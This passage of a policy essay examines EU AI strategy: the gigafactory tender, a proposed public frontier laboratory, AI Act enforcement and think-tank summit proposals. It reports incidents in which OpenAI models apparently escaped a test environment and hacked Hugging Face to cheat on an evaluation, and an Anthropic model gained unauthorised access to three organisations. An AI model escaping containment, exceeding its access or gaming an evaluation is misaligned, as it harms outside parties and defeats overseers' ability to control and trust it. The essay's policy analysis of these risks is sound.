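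However, the 17 per cent limits EU spending and does not entitle the EU to a fixed share of the chips. Under the tender, the EU promises to buy computing time worth up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and the participating states must at least match that amount, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The price of computing time must also cover electricity and the operator's profit, so the EU would probably get less than 17 per cent of the capacity.

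So far the EU has committed only €1 billion, and a further €4 billion depends on the next long-term budget. At the Commission's estimate of at least €4 billion to €5 billion per gigafactory, €1 billion would pay for 20,000 to 25,000 chips. Even if every state matched the EU's maximum and handed over its computing time, the public share of seven gigafactories would be about 240,000 chips.

Chip counts are a crude measure because chips installed in 2028 will be faster than the GB200. Buying time rather than owning a fixed set of chips would also let the EU, if the operators agreed, use its 17 per cent of one gigafactory as 62 days with the whole machine. That would be much more useful for a large training run than a sixth of the machine all year.

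### The case against building it

Kimmo Koski, who runs the Finnish computing centre CSC, told Hogan that Europe should make the most of EuroHPC before inventing something new. But the existing machines are too small for frontier training. In 2024 the eight EuroHPC supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, most of an older generation. EU legislators expected the next frontier models to need at least three to four times as many processors as the best AI factories, the smaller sites attached to those supercomputers (Council of the EU, 2025). Koski also asked what the extra capacity would achieve, and nobody has given a good answer. In December 2025, Science|Business reported that Julia Hess of the think tank Interface doubted the gigafactories would find enough customers, given that Europe had only one frontier laboratory, Mistral. The 2026 tender allows large foreign cloud companies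 to fill the gap, and Open Future notes that their services may fall outside the sovereignty conditions. A public laboratory would be a large European customer, which is a better reason to build one than the 2024 report gave.

Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objects to the goal itself, arguing that a CERN for AI should spread useful AI that benefits citizens and stay out of a race to train ever-bigger models. Petropoulos and colleagues would reply that spreading AI depends on trust, and they cite a survey in which organisations that trusted AI were 26 per cent more likely to adopt it. That correlation does not show that the AI has to be European. A hospital can buy a well-tested foreign model today, so Jones is largely right about adoption. The argument for a European model is that Europe could lose access to foreign ones, a risk that the Anthropic order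 of June 2026 made much more credible.

*The EU's (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that Europe cannot match American and Chinese investment and that current models remain unreliable. CEPS would have Europe give up on AGI and back other technical approaches, such as smaller specialised models or systems that combine neural networks with explicit logic. Juijn and colleagues, from Reddel's team at CFG, also want to fund neglected methods, but they disagree with CEPS about scale. They expect any method that works to need a great deal of computing power before it can compete. Some of the scepticism in late 2025 also rested on the belief that larger models were bringing diminishing returns. Progress in 2026 has gone against that belief, though CEPS's point about investment still holds.

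Hoos and Irgens, two leaders of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, complain that the Commission has borrowed CERN's name without its substance. They want an international treaty, decades of stable funding and public money only, so that no company can influence the research. The CFG plan gives up some of that independence for speed and private capital. A treaty organisation takes years to set up, which is a serious drawback in this field. But the plan's promise to limit industry to an advisory role will be hard to keep if companies provide a large share of the funding.

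Some people who work on AI safety would rather have an inspectorate than another developer. They think the main obstacle is a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research will not fix. A European laboratory two generations behind would hardly change how the leading companies behave, but binding limits and a body to verify them, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, might. The best reply is that inspectors need reliable tests, and nobody yet knows how to prove a frontier model safe. The laboratory could develop those tests, along with chips that help verify compliance. But Britain's AI Security Institute manages without frontier models of its own, so an inspectorate could start without waiting for a €30 billion laboratory. An inspectorate looks like the better first investment for reducing risk from the models that American and Chinese companies are building now.

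### Could it still catch up?

In late 2026 Europe has several parts of the plan. The gigafactory tender is open, and the Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The Commission designed RAISE as a network that coordinates research grants. It has also announced a Frontier AI initiative, which CEPS hoped would steer the gigafactories towards safety and reliability. In December 2025 SPRIND opened a competition for new kinds of AI, having dismissed today's language models as "combustion-engine AI", Science|Business reported. That competition is the closest to Reddel's second option, though it is German rather than European. None of these was set up to employ a large permanent team that trains frontier models.

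Juijn and colleagues chose the figure of 400,000 processors to make the laboratory competitive by 2026. If it opened with the gigafactories in mid-2028, it would be about two years late. The computing power behind leading models has grown fivefold a year recently, and at that rate it would multiply by 25 in two years. Better chips and longer training runs would account for part of the increase, but the 2024 budget would no longer be enough to put the laboratory near the front. Reddel and Pataki warned in 2024 that the EU might be facing its last chance to catch up.

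Petropoulos and colleagues called such pessimism "defeatism" and pointed to DeepSeek, which came close to the leaders with comparatively few resources. A few months later, the Centre for Future Generations noted that DeepSeek had still needed infrastructure worth billions. DeepSeek also had an experienced team, and Europe would have to recruit one from the companies it hoped to catch. A public laboratory could probably get within a year or so of the best models if governments paid for it promptly. Overtaking them would take a scientific breakthrough, which no one can budget for.

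Europe can do safety research before it catches up. The 2024 report already allowed for a laboratory that builds on other developers' open models, and today's best open-weight models trail the leaders by months. The Centre for Future Generations proposed that RAISE start in existing AI factories and on rented machines before the gigafactories open. At the pay the 2024 plan assumed, 300 researchers would cost €150 million a year. They could start the interpretability and reliability work immediately, though they would not free Europe from American suppliers. Governments could see what the team achieved before deciding whether to fund the other 2,700 researchers.

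## European law and international summits as ways to influence frontier AI

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer large models in Europe, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to investigate and fine those companies. Reddel's programme at CFG supported the Act but did not think law would be enough. In 2024 he co-signed a set of requests to the Seoul summit that went much further than the Act, including bans on certain AI agents and on publishing the weights of large models.

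### What the AI Act requires

Under the Act, a "general-purpose AI model" is one that can do many different tasks. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must document how it made the model, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

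Developers have heavier duties if their model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model with about 111 billion parameters reaches that level after 15 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (1.11 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 10^{25}$$

The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests. Under the text of *Article 51* in force since July 2026, as published by the European Commission, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if that model matches the most advanced ones.

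Developers of these models must test them, including by deliberately attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, X has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

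The Act allows developers to publish the weights of a model of any size. Small open models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but developers of open models above the threshold have the same duties as developers of closed ones.

### How the Commission enforces the Act

The AI Office is the supervisor, and *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how its powers escalate. The Office can first demand documents. If those do not settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then order the company to reduce a risk and, in an extreme case, to withdraw the model from the European market.

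The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if a company refuses to hand over information or give access to its model, so it cannot count on a smaller fine by withholding documents that would reveal a breach.

The Office has few people for this work. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

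The EU's effort to simplify its digital laws left these powers in place. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It mainly delays the separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027, or until August 2028 where the AI is part of a product such as a medical device. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

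The first serious case came before the EU's powers to enforce the AI Act took effect. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 through an unknown flaw in another company's software. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

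The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office had questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The documents the companies had volunteered were not enough. By 6 December the Commission was assessing their replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently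 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, but the OpenAI models escaped during a test. In its guidance, the Commission asks developers to assess risks from development as well as use, which supports a broader reading. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question. If it adopted the narrower reading, the Act would not cover the stage at which a new model is least understood.

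### Why CFG wanted more than regulation

The CFG programme's *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* calls the Act "laudable progress" but says that "capital investment and regulatory leadership are not enough". Reddel does not seem to have published his own assessment since enforcement began, so the programme's view is the best guide to his.

The argument is that a law can require a model to be safe, but someone still has to develop ways to check that it is. Developers do most of the testing of their own models. Outside testers usually need the developer's permission to access a model, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The Act partly fixes this by letting the AI Office demand access, but the Office still needs good tests and people to run them. CFG wants Europe to build an industry of independent evaluators, similar to the auditors that financial markets rely on, and to invest in AI for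 cyber defence.

Its more ambitious idea is to build verification into the chips. A chip with a "hardware-enabled mechanism" could reveal how much computing its owner is doing, make it hard to join thousands of chips into an unauthorised cluster, or stop working if someone tampered with it. Rival governments could then check that they were each keeping to an agreement without having to trust each other. No complete version of the mechanism exists, and CFG concedes that clever owners might get around it. Europe also could not introduce it alone, because most companies that design AI chips are in the United States and Britain.

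CFG's case is strongest on testing. The Office can already order evaluations, but more legal powers would not solve the problem that nobody knows how to do them well.

### Five requests for Seoul

The second international summit took place in Seoul in May 2024. Reddel and three other members of the programme asked governments for five things in *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* (Behrens, Janků and colleagues, 2024).

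They wanted a ban on developing "long-term planning agents" until developers could prove them safe. By this they meant systems that devise and carry out complicated strategies, guided partly by goals that the systems form themselves and their makers cannot see. They argued that existing tests could not reliably find or predict such goals.

They asked governments to treat every model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP or more as high-risk and to prohibit developers from open-sourcing these models. Training such a model is expensive but running it is cheap, so criminals who could never afford to develop one could use a published model for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

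The last two requests were about the summits themselves. Governments should meet twice a year, and catastrophic risk should remain the main subject.

The Seoul paper uses the same threshold as the AI Act, but for a different purpose. Under the Act, the developer of a model wrongly caught by the threshold must do some testing and paperwork, and can contest the classification. Under the Seoul proposal, the developer could not publish the model at all. A rough measure is therefore much easier to defend in the Act than in the Seoul proposal.

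### A threshold that should move both ways

Behrens and colleagues wrote that governments should periodically lower the threshold, because better algorithms and hardware let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. A note on the web version, CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, instead advises governments to raise the threshold once they consider models above it safe, explaining that $10^{25}$ FLOP stood for the frontier of models with unknown abilities.

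Both reasons are sensible, but they lead to very different thresholds. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, as Negele and colleagues estimated, it falls eightfold in two years. A threshold meant to catch the same abilities would have fallen to about $1.25 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by May 2026. Leading developers' computing power was growing fivefold a year, so a threshold that followed the frontier would have risen to $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP over the same period, 200 times as high.

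Under the note, the threshold can rise only if someone judges the larger models safe, and the science for this is immature, according to the programme itself. Until it improves, only the reason for lowering the threshold applies. At $1.25 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the ban on open release would cover a model with 14 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. The four probably did not intend this consequence of their rule.

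The formula also has a gap because it counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, and many recent models, including several Chinese open-weight ones, use only some of theirs. A very large model that used 40 billion parameters per token could train on 15 trillion tokens with $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about a third of the 2024 threshold.

The Commission has the same problem with the Act. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) predicted in April 2026 that tens of models would pass the existing threshold within months. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, but the July amendments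 left it at $10^{25}$. With about 38 people in its safety team, the Office cannot examine dozens of models closely. A higher threshold would help it concentrate on the strongest models, provided it used its power to designate smaller ones that turned out to be dangerous.

### From bans to risk thresholds

For the Paris summit in February 2025 the programme asked for less. Eva Behrens and Bengüsu Özcan signed CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*. Reddel did not, although he directed the programme. They dropped the two bans and asked governments to do four things:

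- agree that the world needs common risk thresholds for advanced AI
- adopt interim thresholds at once and revise them as knowledge improves
- settle on shared definitions of terms such as "frontier AI" and "deception"
- create national regulators by the end of 2025 to apply the international standards.

The interim thresholds would combine a limit on training compute with a short list of worrying abilities. A model would cross a threshold if it could copy itself, alter and improve its own code, or help someone make biological agents. Experts would later turn these descriptions into measurable tests.

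Behrens and Özcan took the approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where countries agree on standards internationally and apply them at home. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, describes which regulators a country should have and what they should do, such as granting licences and carrying out inspections, but leaves the details to each government. A country could also accept another's finding that a model was low-risk, which would save developers from repeating the process in every country.

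Aviation and nuclear regulators can draw on decades of accidents and measurements, which AI regulators do not have. The programme replies that experts in radiology and food safety also set provisional limits by consensus when data were scarce. That is a fair defence of acting early, but radiologists can measure a dose, while a threshold such as "able to improve its own code" is a matter of degree. AI now writes most of the software at the leading laboratories, so on a loose reading their models have already crossed that threshold. The paper does not specify what a government should do when a model crosses it, and without an agreed response the threshold serves only as a warning.

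### What the summits agreed

The Seoul summit achieved a small part of the programme's aims. Governments accepted that they had a role in identifying thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. Sixteen developers voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Neither the governments' statement nor the developers' commitments contained a ban or a common compute threshold.

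The dominant message at the Paris summit was that AI's opportunities now outweighed its threats, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interpreted the change of name from "safety" to "action" as a turn towards adoption. Sixty countries signed a declaration that set no risk thresholds but favoured AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as quoted in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025).

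The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's declaration. Euronews (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the declaration weak and said this was why they had not signed. His explanation fits Britain better than the United States, whose vice-president had used the summit to warn against too much regulation. Reddel does not appear to have published his own assessment.

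India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The gap between summits had grown from six months to nine and then to a year, so governments did not adopt the twice-yearly schedule. None of the three summits banned planning agents or open release.

The fourth Paris request proved difficult even inside the EU, where the law already required member states to designate national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for supervising AI, according to a European Parliament briefing.

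### Were the bans a good idea?

Agents that plan and carry out long tasks are now ordinary products. In May 2024 few businesses depended on them, so a ban would have caused little disruption. Behrens and colleagues mentioned Devin, an early coding agent, as one of that year's surprises. Their warning carries more weight since the attack on Hugging Face, in which capable agents took a harmful route that their developer had failed to block.

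The definition of "long-term planning agent" was the weak point. If it means any system that can pursue a complicated plan, the ban would cover today's coding assistants. If it means only systems with hidden goals of their own, a regulator could not apply it, because according to the paper no test reveals those goals. The narrower definition might not have covered the OpenAI models, because they were pursuing a goal their developer had set, to do well on an evaluation, though in a surprising way.

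The four also wanted to stop development, not only sale, until developers knew how to build transparent and fully controllable agents. Researchers would find it hard to learn this without agents to study. They could study weaker ones in sealed environments, though the July escape started in an environment OpenAI had thought secure. Requiring a licence to develop agents above a certain level of ability, with outside inspection of the test environment, would have addressed much of the same concern and still allowed the research.

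The case against open release is that nobody can undo it. The Commission can recall a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not copies that thousands of people have already downloaded, and any of those people can remove the safeguards. This is a good reason to prohibit publishing a model that would substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

The ban was too broad as a rule for all models above $10^{25}$ FLOP. The proposal assumed that most open research would be unaffected because open models were generally smaller, but that became less true every year. The best open-weight models now come from China, so unless China joined and enforced the agreement, it would have removed European and American models from circulation and left the strongest ones available. Europe would also have lost its fallback for the next time Washington cuts off access to closed models.

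The programme seems to have changed its position, since its 2026 preparedness report favours research on safer open release and does not repeat the proposal for a ban. That research may never remove the original worry. A ban based on a demonstrated dangerous ability would address that worry better than one based on the size of the training run, but it would again depend on reliable tests.

### What Europe can still get from summits

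On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Brussels is also considering a global agreement now that the American midterm elections are over, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

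The G20 is a better place for this than another gathering of willing countries, because the United States, China and the EU are all members. But it works by consensus, so it is very unlikely to ban open release or any kind of agent. The US government already resents European enforcement. Soares reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law.

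Disclosure of incidents looks more achievable. The AI Act already obliges developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so Europe could offer its procedure as a model for an international one. Even a government that opposes regulation has little to lose from hearing promptly that an agent has escaped. Agreement on how to test models is also within reach. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea already belong to a network that is developing shared methods. If the AI Office produces useful evaluations, Christoph expects regulators elsewhere to build on them. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) makes a similar case for the Code of Practice as a playbook other governments can learn from.

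In both areas, Europe's influence depends on how well it enforces its own law. If the Commission gets a full account of the 2026 incidents and requires changes that other regulators find convincing, its negotiators will have something to offer in 2027. If the companies can delay for a year, or the courts rule that the Act does not cover escapes during testing, the EU will be asking the G20 for disclosures it could not get under its own law.
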